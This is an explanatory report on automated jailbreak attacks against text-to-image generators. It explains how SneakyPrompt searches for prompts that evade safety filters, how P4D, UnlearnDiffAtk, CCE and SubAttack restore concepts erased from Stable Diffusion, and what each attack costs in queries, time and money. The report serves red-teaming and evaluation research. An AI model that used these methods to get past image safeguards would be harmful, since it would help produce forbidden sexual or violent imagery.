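# The speed, cost and automation of prompt attacks on text-to-image models

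## Image generators, their safety filters and the cost of an attack

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 brought these models to a wide public in 2022. In November 2026, OpenAI's users were making about 4 billion images a week, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

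The companies that run these services forbid some pictures, chiefly sexual, violent and hateful ones, and use safety filters to block requests for them. People have tried to word requests to get past the filters for as long as filters have existed. Since 2023 researchers have also written programs that search for a wording the filters miss, or for a set of numbers that can replace the wording. Much of this work is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before abusers do. How far automation helps abusers depends on how much time, hardware and money an attack takes. A method that needs a rack of graphics cards and an hour per picture poses a different threat from one that runs in a second on a laptop.

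### From prompt to picture

Most attacks in the research target Stable Diffusion, because its code and weights are public. This diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model's parts work in sequence.

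The text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Stable Diffusion uses a public encoder named CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions until a picture and its caption produced similar numbers. CLIP can therefore compare words with images, and both the filters and many of the attacks rely on this ability.

Then the denoising begins. The program fills a grid with random numbers, and a network estimates how much of what it sees is noise, given the embedding and the current step. It makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

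ε = ε(no prompt) + g × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with g greater than 1

Here ε is the estimated noise, and a larger g makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The program subtracts a portion of ε, feeds the cleaner grid back into the network and repeats, usually for tens of steps. The whole process runs on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the final result into pixels.

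Image generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a prompt that got past the safety filter once may fail on the next try. The text encoder runs once per prompt, while the denoising network runs at every step, so an attack that uses only the encoder needs far less computation.

Some of the biggest current services may not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator inside ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it, whereas DALL·E was a diffusion model. The architecture of later versions is less clear, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safeguards but not architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the generator sold as Nano Banana 2, gives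 only the language model it is built on, and *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists the image-rendering component as undisclosed. An attack that relies on computing through Stable Diffusion's denoising steps has no direct equivalent on an autoregressive generator. However, the filters around such a generator are of the same kinds, and a prompt written for one generator can always be tried on another.

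### Where the safeguards sit

A prompt filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest kind looks for blacklisted words. A more refined kind compares embeddings. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, which blocks a prompt p if its embedding is within a distance τ of the embedding of any prompt p\* on a list of unsafe prompts. Raising τ catches more disguised requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

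An image filter examines the finished picture, typically with a classifier trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable images. A prompt filter uses less computation when it blocks a request, because the request never reaches the generator, but it relies on the prompt's wording to predict what the picture would show. An image filter can check the picture itself, but only after the generator has produced it in full.

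Some filters compare the image with text. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), whose *SneakyPrompt* was an early automated attack, put Stable Diffusion's built-in filter in this group. The filter uses CLIP to turn the finished image into an embedding, measures how close it is to the stored embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, and withholds the image if it is too close to any of them.

In concept erasure, engineers change the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen subject, such as nudity, while preserving its other abilities as far as possible. A related method leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from forbidden content. When asked for an erased subject, the model returns some other picture instead of refusing. Erasure appeals most to publishers of open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out a separate filter program, while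 a change to the weights is part of the model file. Attackers have found ways to bring erased subjects back, with results that vary a good deal between erasure methods.

Commercial services run several checks in sequence, but companies do not publish the details. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sketches the typical sequence as a keyword check, a check on the meaning of the prompt, the generator, and a check on the image. OpenAI's account of its 2025 system fits this outline, except that the chat model that receives the request can first decline to start the image tool.

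OpenAI also tested the effect of adding the chat model's refusals to prompt and output blocking, by replaying thousands of adversarial conversations that outside testers had written by hand. The share of cases in which the system avoided a forbidden image rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests it fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. Wrongful refusals therefore more than doubled for a 1.6-point gain in safety, though this material contained many borderline requests. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the share fulfilled fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. No company makes its filters strict enough to block every forbidden image, because they would also block too many permitted requests.

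### What makes a prompt adversarial

An adversarial prompt must pass the safeguard and still produce a picture that shows what the safeguard was meant to block. In Yang and colleagues' formal definition, F(M, p) equals 1 when the filter F around model M blocks prompt p, and 0 when it lets p through. If the filter blocks a target prompt t, so that F(M, t) = 1, then a prompt a is adversarial relative to t when F(M, a) = 0 and the picture M(a) resembles the picture M(t).

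One demonstration avoided unpleasant images by putting a filter that forbids cats and dogs around DALL·E 2. A prompt bypasses this filter if it passes and produces a forbidden animal. A request for an empty windowsill passes but produces no cat, so it doesn't count. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult because the closer a prompt stays to the forbidden meaning, the more likely the filter is to catch it. An automated attack searches for the narrow range of prompts that meet both conditions.

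The attacker has to measure how closely a new picture resembles the blocked one, which the service never releases. Yang and colleagues therefore use CLIP to compare the new picture with the text of the original request, and accept it if the similarity is above a set threshold. If the subject has been erased from the model itself, there may be no filter to pass, and the attacker mainly has to make the model draw that subject again.

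### What the attacker can reach

Attackers have the most access when they have the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. They can then compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would change the output, and use them to improve a prompt instead of guessing. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), another survey, points out that white-box access is normal for open-source models.

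Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare the computing needed for three goals that attacks on erased models have used. Getting a classifier to label the finished image as forbidden takes the most, because each correction has to pass through the image generation process. Matching the noise estimates of an unerased model takes less, and matching embeddings in CLIP takes the least.

An attacker may instead have only a public text encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so an attacker's own copy encodes prompts exactly as the target's does. DALL·E 2 used an unpublished version of CLIP, so Yang and colleagues had to assume that a related public version would respond similarly.

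An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and see the images or refusals that come back. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that seeing whether each prompt is refused lets the attacker locate the filter's boundary one prompt at a time. Their own defence returns a cleaned-up picture instead of a refusal, partly to withhold that information.

Some attackers develop a prompt on an open model or a public encoder and submit it to the target only once it is finished. *GenBreak* (2025), which trains a language model to write prompts, attacks commercial services this way. It prepares the prompts on a substitute model, without feedback from the real target.

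These levels can be combined. SneakyPrompt, for example, pairs a local encoder with queries to the service. Papers label the levels inconsistently, so a paper's label is a poor guide to what its attack would cost. GenBreak calls its no-contact setting "black-box", a term others use for attacks that make hundreds of trial queries. In *Responsible Diffusion*, "gray-box" means access to the half-denoised images, whereas in GenBreak it means seeing the picture even when the filter has flagged it.

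### What an attack costs

Preparation is work the attacker does once, such as training a language model to write prompts or computing a direction in embedding space that stands for a forbidden subject. Computing time per prompt recurs with each new picture. For example, *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) limited its comparison to 100 prompts because the three older attacks in it were so slow.

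Queries cost money, take time and leave a record. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) lists prices of $30 per million image tokens (the units of output that the companies bill) for OpenAI's generator and $60 for Google's. A picture from Nano Banana 2 uses at most about 4,000 tokens, or 24 cents, and arrives in four to six seconds. A hundred queries sent one after another would take at most ten minutes and cost up to $24, plus small charges for text, if Google billed them all. A single determined person could easily afford that, but the expense would be considerable for someone who wants thousands of different pictures. Yang and colleagues note that re-using a finished prompt saves queries and lowers the risk of detection, but succeeds less often because the random starting noise changes.

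Human skill is the hardest cost to put in dollars. Mustafa and colleagues study prompts that people write in ordinary language without tools, which need no computing before the request itself but take time and ingenuity. An attack can also require great skill only once, when a research team invents an optimisation method, because running the team's published code takes much less.

The expected cost of one successful image brings these together:

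cost per success = (P/N + c + q × r + h) / s

P is the cost of preparation and N the number of prompts that share it, so P/N is the preparation cost per prompt. For each prompt, c is the computing cost, q the number of queries, r the price of a query and h the value of the person's time. Dividing by s, the share of prompts that succeed, spreads the cost of failed prompts over the successful ones. The formula counts one image per successful prompt and leaves out costs that are hard to price, such as a suspended account.

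An attack's running time per prompt is a poor guide to its cost without knowing how much preparation it needed and how many prompts will share that expense. In a hypothetical example, one attack costs $20 to prepare and nothing to reuse, while another needs no preparation but costs $0.50 in computing per prompt. If they succeed equally often and their other costs are the same, the prepared attack costs $2 per prompt over 10 prompts, four times as much as the other. The two cost the same at 40 prompts, and the prepared attack is cheaper after that. Over 400 prompts, it costs $0.05 per prompt, a tenth as much as the other. If the prepared attack succeeded only half as often, the two would reach the same cost per success at 80 prompts.

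### Attack success rate

The s in the formula is the attack success rate (ASR), the number that attack papers report most prominently. It is the share of test prompts for which an attack yields an image judged forbidden, and a prompt may get several chances. Mustafa and colleagues define ASR-N as the share of prompts for which at least one of N images gets past the filters and shows forbidden content. ASR-1 therefore allows one image per prompt, and ASR-4 allows four. *Reason2Attack* (2025) is among the papers that follow this convention, and it reports the number of queries separately as a measure of efficiency.

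The number of images allowed per prompt has a large effect on the reported success rate. If each image has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K images is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 20%, all four images fail with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the attack succeeds on 59% of prompts. The same attack could therefore be accurately reported with a success rate of 20% or 59%, depending on whether one or four images are allowed. The cost per successful image is the same in both cases because the attacker needs to generate five images on average to get one.

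Generating more images per prompt raises an attack's success rate less than it would if every image had the same independent chance of success. *HTS-Attack* (2024) reports that an older attack, MMA-Diffusion, beat Stable Diffusion's built-in filter 24.0% of the time with one image (ASR-1) and 47.5% with four (ASR-4). Independence would have given about 67% with four. The gap is probably because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts never work and the other half work 40% of the time. ASR-1 is then 20%, but ASR-4 is 44%, compared with 59% if every prompt worked 20% of the time, because extra images don't help with prompts that never work. Nobody can reliably convert one rate into the other, so a comparison that mixes them is of very little use.

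An attack's reported success rate also depends on the judge, a person or more often a program, that decides which images count as forbidden. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from language models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks at 96.0% when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, and at 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. For images, *RISE* (2026) attributes much of the 30–50% success that recent papers report against well-defended generators to badly calibrated judges and lucky random starts. When it re-tested older methods with a recalibrated judge, their success rates fell to zero or close to it.

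A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when an attack is allowed more images. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still have an ASR-4 (the rate of at least one success in four images) of about 19%.

In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to produce violations, the larger of its two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models made a harmless picture 77.0% of the time, the filters blocked 21.9% of attempts, and 1.09% ended with a forbidden image shown to the user. These figures come from a fixed set of prompts, so they don't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Whether OpenAI's 1.09% would grow like that depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt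 has a small chance of getting through, repeated attempts make success more likely. But if a few prompts always get through and the rest never do, repeating a failed prompt doesn't help, and the attacker has to find new ones.

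## SneakyPrompt: searching with queries to the service

### Evading the filter by hand

Stability AI added a safety filter to Stable Diffusion three days before its public release in August 2022. Within weeks, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) had reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The developers had published the filter's code but stored its 17 forbidden concepts only as embeddings, so nobody could read what it blocked. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through CLIP and looked for matching embeddings. They recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so users could request either without disguising their prompts.

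For sexual images, they described a manual trick called prompt dilution, which adds unrelated detail to the scene. The filter checks an embedding of the whole picture, and the extra detail moves that embedding further from any single forbidden concept. One diluted prompt got past the filter about half the time, but they gave it only as an illustration and didn't measure a success rate over a larger set of prompts.

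Yang and colleagues later tried the published examples. About 33% of attempts got past Stable Diffusion's filter and none got past DALL·E 2's. The 33% is rough because there were few examples and the two versions of the paper differ on what it measures. The May 2023 preprint gives 33.30% for prompts tried once and 23.51% for repeated use, whereas the version accepted by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gives 33.30% for repeated use. The test also put the manual method at a disadvantage, because it took prompts written for one filter and tried them unchanged on another. Still, *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023), which used dilution to strengthen a different attack on online services, also found dilution ineffective on its own.

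A patient person would do better by watching what the filter refuses and rewording the request each time. SneakyPrompt automates that process.

### How the search works

Yang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, described SneakyPrompt as the first automated framework for getting past the filters of image generators. The attacker needs black-box access to the target and runs a public text encoder on a local computer.

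The program starts from a prompt that the filter blocks. It replaces the words most likely to have caused the refusal with other tokens (words or fragments of words) and sends the altered prompt to the generator. A refusal results in a penalty, which grows with each query. If the generator returns a picture, CLIP measures how well it matches the original request, and a closer match gives a higher reward. The program uses the penalty or reward to adjust a small network that proposes the next set of tokens, then tries again.

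The search stops when a picture matches well enough. It also stops early if the rewards no longer change or if it would have to replace too much of the prompt, and then returns the best attempt so far.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a reward and changes its behaviour accordingly. The change after each query follows from a short formula:

loss = −r × ln P

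Here r is the reward and P is the probability the network gave to the tokens it chose. The program adjusts the network slightly to lower the loss, which makes the same choice more likely next time if r is positive and less likely if r is negative.

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so replacing one word with just two tokens allows about 2.4 billion combinations. A brute-force search draws candidates at random, without using earlier refusals to guide its choices. If one candidate in a thousand works, the search will need about a thousand more queries on average, however many it has already made. A learned search spends more of its queries on tokens that did well in earlier ones.

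Yang and colleagues also tried two searches that use the local encoder to choose tokens. Greedy search builds the replacement one token at a time, always taking the token that keeps the prompt's embedding closest to the original's. Beam search does the same with several partial candidates at once. Neither search considers the filter when choosing tokens, so both favour the prompts that the filter is most likely to catch. The table gives the results against Stable Diffusion's own filter, along with those of TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, three older programs by other researchers for fooling text classifiers.

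| Method | Mean queries per prompt | Passed the filter after the search | Passed when reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt (learned search) | 9.5 | 100% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 27.6 | 99% | 29% |
| TextBugger | 41.5 | 100% | 39% |
| BAE | 43.3 | 94% | 27% |
| Greedy search | 189 | 78% | 37% |
| Beam search | 405 | 87% | 46% |
| Brute force | 1,094 | 100% | 61% |

SneakyPrompt's learned search needed less than a hundredth as many queries as brute force, but brute force is a weak baseline. It needed about a third as many queries as TextFooler, an earlier method.

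Some of the reduction in queries probably has little to do with learning, because the learned search could stop early and return its best attempt, whereas the brute-force search could run for up to 5,000 queries. Yang and colleagues credit both the learning and the early stop but don't measure their effects separately. Even with fewer queries, the learned search produced images closer to the intended ones than any other method in the table did. Its FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures (lower means more alike), was 108, against 128 for brute force and 149 for TextFooler.

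### Results on seven filters

For the main experiment, ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts for forbidden pictures and 100 harmless ones about dogs and cats. SneakyPrompt attacked Stable Diffusion protected by each of six filters in turn. It also attacked DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's paid interface, with whatever filter OpenAI was running. The local computing used two GeForce RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model sold to gamers.

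| Filter | What it checks | Parameters | Original prompts blocked | Passed after the search | Mean queries | Passed when reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 67.0 million | 94% | 79% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own | Image against concepts | 0 | 63% | 100% | 9.5 | 69% |
| Image classifier | Image | 2.3 million | 75% | 100% | 17.2 | 72% |
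| Classifier on CLIP embeddings | Image | 0.2 million | 82% | 100% | 22.3 | 70% |
| Dog and cat classifier | Image | 2.2 million | 81% | 99% | 17.3 | 59% |
| DALL·E 2's own | Unknown | Unknown | 100% | 57% | 24.5 | 100% |

On Stable Diffusion, the search got past the filters 96% of the time and took 14.7 queries, on average. The filters weren't especially strong to begin with, since Stable Diffusion's own filter let through 37% of the original prompts without an attack.

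DALL·E 2 was the more important target, because people who run Stable Diffusion themselves can switch its filter off. The search succeeded for 57% of prompts on DALL·E 2, compared with 1% for TextBugger and 0% for the other earlier methods.

These figures are the same in the preprint and the IEEE version, but the two define the bypass rate differently. The preprint counts a success only if the picture keeps its forbidden content, while the IEEE version counts every final prompt that gets past the filter and measures the content separately. It is therefore safer to read the 57% for DALL·E 2 as the share of prompts that got through its filter, which is a looser standard than attack success. On Stable Diffusion, most of the content seems to have survived. The average CLIP similarity between picture and request was 0.27 to 0.29 for the adversarial prompts, depending on the filter, and 0.30 for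 the original prompts with the filter removed.

If failed searches used as many queries as successful ones, 24.5 queries per search and a 57% success rate work out to about 43 queries per successful prompt. At about 15 cents a picture, the highest price for Nano Banana 2 today, that would cost roughly $6. This is only a rough guide, since a current service might be much harder to bypass, and repeated refused requests might get the account banned.

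The conference's reviewers complained that DALL·E 2 was the only closed service in the study. Yang and colleagues replied that many of the others had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much for queries.

An attacker can cut the number of queries by doing more of the work locally. In one variant, the program uses the public encoder to compare the altered prompt with the original, and contacts the service only when the two are close enough. Against Stable Diffusion's filter, this took 2.2 queries on average instead of 9.5, and 96% of prompts still got through. However, the pictures matched the request less closely, because the program never checked them against it. The local encoder doesn't have to match the target's. The main search needed 9.5 queries with a different encoder and 9.6 with an identical one, although the identical one gave pictures closer to the intended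 content.

Many of the prompts contained strings that aren't words in any language, so Yang and colleagues tested a filter that rejected non-English words and restricted their search to common English ones. The search then needed up to about four more queries, depending on the other filter in use. TextBugger, which relies partly on misspellings, fell from 100% to 36%. A prompt made of ordinary words can still read very strangely. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, argues that swapping individual tokens leaves unnatural text that detectors can spot more easily.

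### Reusing a prompt that worked

Yang and colleagues distinguish one-time attacks, in which the attacker runs a new search for each picture, from re-use attacks, in which someone submits a prompt that an earlier search found. They treat re-use as the normal case and define it to include prompts obtained from other people.

Prompts that had bypassed a text filter did so every time they were reused, because the filter gives the same result for the same words until its operator updates it. Prompts that had bypassed an image filter did so again only 59% to 72% of the time, because each new image starts from new noise.

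The filters' scores help explain why so many adversarial prompts fail when reused. Four of the filters give a score from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. The adversarial prompts, or the pictures they produced, averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. The search stops soon after it finds a prompt that gets through, so its results tend to score just below the threshold, and a new picture from the same prompt can easily score above it. Reuse was even less reliable when the pictures had to match the original request more closely, since the closest pictures are also most like what the filter blocks.

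On DALL·E 2, every prompt that had worked once passed the filter again when reused. This may be because OpenAI's filter mainly checked the prompt, though OpenAI hadn't published enough to confirm it. However, the reused prompts produced pictures further from the intended ones, with the distance on the FID scale rising from 164 to 225. For comparison, pictures of cats and dogs scored 299 against real sexual and violent images. Many of the reused prompts may therefore have produced something fairly tame.

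Someone who reuses a prompt from another person's search avoids nearly all of the work. They need no graphics card, encoder or programming skill, and they don't send the string of failed requests that might expose a searcher. If a prompt has a 69% chance of passing Stable Diffusion's filter each time, a user needs about 1.4 tries on average to get a picture through, compared with 9.5 queries for the search. If 100 people share the prompt, the search adds only about a tenth of a query per person.

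However, a shared prompt describes only one scene, so anyone who wants a different picture needs a different prompt. The company can also easily block a prompt it has seen. MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (November 2023) reported that the researchers' prompts no longer produced forbidden images on DALL·E 2 after the team told OpenAI about them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version in the study, was still vulnerable.

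The team had also published its code, which is harder to make obsolete than a list of prompts because blocking one prompt doesn't stop a new search from finding another. Whether a new search would have worked against the updated DALL·E 2 depends on what OpenAI changed, and MIT Technology Review got no comment from the company on the findings.

### Are larger filters harder to beat?

Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are more robust, but their results don't support this well. If it were true, companies could make attacks harder just by training bigger filters.

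Only four of the filters on Stable Diffusion were trained classifiers with a known size. The smallest, with 0.2 million parameters, took the most queries to beat, at 22.3. The largest, with 67 million, took 19.7, and the two in between took about 17 each. Size and number of queries appear related only if the word list and Stable Diffusion's own filter, which took the fewest queries, count as filters of size zero.

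Counting Stable Diffusion's filter as having zero parameters is odd. It has no trained classifier of its own, but it runs every picture through CLIP, a bigger network than any classifier in the table. The 0.2-million-parameter classifier also relies on CLIP. If CLIP is counted, these two filters are the largest, and one of them took more than twice as many queries as the other.

The bypass rate is the best evidence for the claim. The text classifier was the largest filter by the researchers' count, and on Stable Diffusion it was the only one that stopped a substantial share of the attacks. But this is only one filter, and it also differs from most of the others in that it checks the prompt rather than the image. It did nothing to stop reused prompts, although the researchers say the relationship holds for reuse too.

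A later test with five of the same filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives a different ranking. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) ran SneakyPrompt on 400 prompts, 100 each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. Its prompts got past the word list 50% of the time and past the much larger text classifier 67% of the time, so the word list did better here. The three filters that check images let through 91% to 98%. The result for Stable Diffusion's own filter is less damning than it sounds, because Rando and colleagues had found that it looks only for sexual content, so it would probably have passed many of the non-sexual prompts unaltered.

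The same test included GuardT2I, a defence that rewrites a suspicious prompt in plainer language and checks the result. SneakyPrompt got past it only 18% of the time, compared with 88% for Latent Guard, another specialised defence. A filter's method seems to matter much more than its size.

### Later tests

Researchers, including Mustafa and colleagues in 2026, still use SneakyPrompt as a standard comparison. It usually performs worse than the newer method in the same paper, but these comparisons may exaggerate the difference because researchers have much more reason to tune their own attack carefully than a rival's.

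*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports much lower numbers for SneakyPrompt than the original study did. In its tests, about 33% of SneakyPrompt's prompts got past the prompt filters. When each prompt was allowed four images, automated detectors found an unsafe one for between 5% and 21% of prompts, depending on the system under attack and the detector. So at least a third of the prompts that passed the filters, and often far more, produced no image that the detector flagged, a kind of failure that the 2023 bypass rates don't measure.

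The method has done better against image agents, in which a language model plans the work and calls image tools to carry it out. *OrchJail* (2026) tested SneakyPrompt on three of them. In one test, SneakyPrompt succeeded for 52% of prompts, compared with 66% for OrchJail's own attack, which was designed for agents. In the paper's query counts, SneakyPrompt averaged 15.0 queries per prompt and OrchJail 13.7. After three years of further work, an attack that learned from the target's responses succeeded more often but still needed more than a dozen queries per prompt.

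## Attacks on concept-erased models using their weights

A concept-erased model never refuses a request, so an attack can't learn from refusals as SneakyPrompt does. Researchers usually attack these models with white-box access instead, using gradients to guide the search.

Researchers want to find out whether erasure has removed a model's ability to draw a subject or only made that ability hard to trigger. If an attack gets the model to draw the subject again, and nobody has changed its weights since the erasure, then the model had kept some of the ability. A failed attack doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because a better attack might still succeed.

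These attacks are less useful to abusers than one might expect from their success rates. The erased models in the studies are mostly altered copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and anyone who can run the altered copy can also download the original, which can still generate the erased subject. An attack would be more useful to an abuser if a company had published only the erased version of a model. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives insiders and leaked weights as further reasons to test with full access.

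### Matching noise with two models or one

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, present their attack, P4D, as a tool that developers can use to find weaknesses before release. It needs both the erased model and the original. The original first draws the forbidden subject, and the program adds noise to that picture. Both models then estimate the noise, the original with the plain request p and the erased model with a candidate prompt p′. P4D searches for the p′ that makes this difference as small as possible:

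‖ε₀(z, p) − ε₁(z, p′)‖²

Here z is the noisy picture, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the noise estimates from the original and erased models. The double bars mean that the program squares the differences and adds them up. Two models that remove the same noise at every step should produce similar pictures.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, found a way to do without the original model. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from a target picture of the subject, which can come from the internet. The program adds noise ε to the picture itself, so it already knows the correct answer and doesn't need a second model to supply one. It searches for the p′ that minimises the erased model's average error:

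A(p′) = average of ‖ε − ε₁(x, p′)‖²

In this formula x is the noisy target picture, and the average covers different amounts and patterns of noise.

The reason this works is that a diffusion model estimates noise more accurately when the prompt fits the picture. The model can therefore double as a classifier that picks the best caption from a list. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that p′ is the right one is roughly

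P(p′) = e^(−A(p′)) / [e^(−A(p′)) + K]

where K is the sum of the same term over the competing captions. K doesn't depend on p′, so the prompt with the lowest error is also the most probable caption. Zhang and colleagues get to their objective through an inequality, but with a fixed list of competing captions the step is exact.

Gradients alone can't produce a prompt, because they lead to points between words. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D round to the nearest tokens in CLIP's vocabulary as they search, so the result is something a person could type. UnlearnDiffAtk puts a few extra tokens in front of the original prompt. One version of P4D generates a whole new prompt, and another inserts tokens among the original words. Chin and colleagues found that the two versions worked about equally well.

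On a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took 26.3 minutes per prompt for sexual, violent and illegal content, and P4D took 34.7. P4D is slower mostly because it also runs the original model. At each step, both programs run the erased model forwards to get its estimate and backwards to get the gradient, and P4D adds a forward run of the original. A backward run typically takes one to two times as long as a forward run, so the extra forward run should make P4D's steps a third to a half longer. P4D took 32% longer for sexual, violent and illegal content, 31% longer when the attacks restored Van Gogh's painting style, and 39% longer when they restored objects such as churches and parachutes.

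UnlearnDiffAtk was only slightly more successful than P4D, though. Against Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early and widely tested erasure method, it brought back nudity for 76% of prompts, compared with 70% for P4D. The two were about equally successful on violent content. These rates include prompts that produced the erased content without an attack.

Even the faster attack is slow, at 26.3 minutes per prompt. The three categories of harmful content contained 1,625 prompts, so one card would need about a month to attack a single erased model with all of them. A developer can shorten this by testing a sample of the prompts or using more cards.

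P4D is slow but can still be worth running. Chin and colleagues found that it could alter about half of the prompts that existing safeguards had handled correctly so that they produced forbidden pictures. Some safeguards also hindered the search for prompts more than they blocked the final picture. With such a safeguard switched off during the search, P4D found working prompts more easily, and those prompts still worked when the safeguard was switched back on. A developer who ran the search only with the safeguard on would therefore have overestimated how safe the model was.

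### Learning a new word once

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk start from scratch for every prompt. Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), which Minh Pham and colleagues published in 2024, instead learns a made-up word that the attacker can use in place of the subject's name in any prompt. The attacker keeps the erased model's weights fixed and adjusts the new word's embedding until it helps the model remove noise from pictures of the subject. CCE minimizes the same kind of error as UnlearnDiffAtk, but it doesn't have to round the result to real words.

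Chen and colleagues' own attack, SubAttack, requires the new word to be a mixture of existing ones:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, with no α below 0

Here, v₁ to vₙ are the embeddings of tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and the α's are their weights in the mixture. The result is readable because the tokens with the largest weights show what the model still associates with the subject. For models from which churches had supposedly been erased, these tokens included biblical names and "kirk", the Scots word for a church. The program then removes the direction of v from the whole vocabulary and learns another mixture from what is left, repeating these steps until it has five embeddings at right angles to one another. The paper's proposed defence, SubDefense, is based on the same removal step.

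The researchers compared the attacks on models that had nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches erased, with four erasure methods for each subject. Each of these 12 tests used 900 pairs of a prompt and a seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise. The success rates below are averages over the 12 tests.

| Attack | What it learns | Mean success | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 34% | – |
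| UnlearnDiffAtk | A new prompt for every pair | 67% | 906.6 |
| CCE | One embedding per subject | 85% | 11.4 |
| SubAttack | Five embeddings per subject | 89% | 54.2 |

The first row shows that Forget-Me-Not, one of the four erasure methods, left a model that still generated nudity for 90% of the pairs, so an attack that scored 100% on it added only ten percentage points.

SubAttack's small lead over CCE may come mostly from having more attempts. SubAttack makes five pictures for each pair, one per embedding, and succeeds if any of them shows the subject, while CCE makes only one. Chen and colleagues repeated SubAttack's learning 18 times and tried the results on a smaller test. On average, the first embedding alone succeeded 62% of the time, and the first five together succeeded 78% of the time. CCE might well match SubAttack if it also made five pictures per pair.

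UnlearnDiffAtk's low average should also be treated with some caution, because a rival team ran the attack. For churches erased with Forget-Me-Not, Chen and colleagues measured a 35% success rate, below the 52% they got with no attack. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96% for the same combination. Zhang's team counts prompts that work unaltered as successes, so its rate can't fall below the no-attack rate, but that explains only part of the gap.

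Success with a freely chosen embedding like CCE's is weak evidence that the subject was still in the model, because people use the same technique to make models draw things they never saw in training, such as a user's own dog. SubAttack provides stronger evidence, because its embeddings, learned on erased models, also produced the subject in the original Stable Diffusion 84% to 98% of the time. This suggests that the attack used old associations that erasure had left intact. The four erasure methods change only the network that removes noise, so the text encoder still processes the subject's name and related words exactly as before.

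Some subjects were much harder to bring back than others. Against ESD, SubAttack restored parachutes for 89% of pairs, but garbage trucks for only 31% and tench, a kind of fish, for 27%.

### The cost of each picture

CCE took 656 seconds to learn its embedding for nudity on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre card. Averaged across 900 pairs, that is 0.73 seconds per pair. SubAttack took 2,551 seconds to learn its five embeddings, or 2.83 seconds per pair.

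Nearly all of the remaining time went to ordinary image generation, which took just over ten seconds per picture. CCE therefore took 11.4 seconds per pair in total, and SubAttack, which generated five pictures per pair, took 54.2 seconds. At these rates, one card would process all 900 pairs in less than three hours with CCE, about 14 hours with SubAttack and more than nine days with UnlearnDiffAtk.

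However, the average of 0.73 seconds depends on the size of the researchers' test set. The next table uses the measured times to show how the average changes with fewer pairs.

| Pairs that share the learning | CCE, seconds per pair | SubAttack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 2,602 | 907 |
| 10 | 76 | 306 | 907 |
| 100 | 17 | 77 | 907 |
| 900 | 11 | 54 | 907 |

CCE is faster than UnlearnDiffAtk even for a single pair, and SubAttack is faster from the third pair on. UnlearnDiffAtk's per-prompt search therefore has hardly any speed advantage, even when the attacker wants only a few pictures. Its main advantage is that its output is text.

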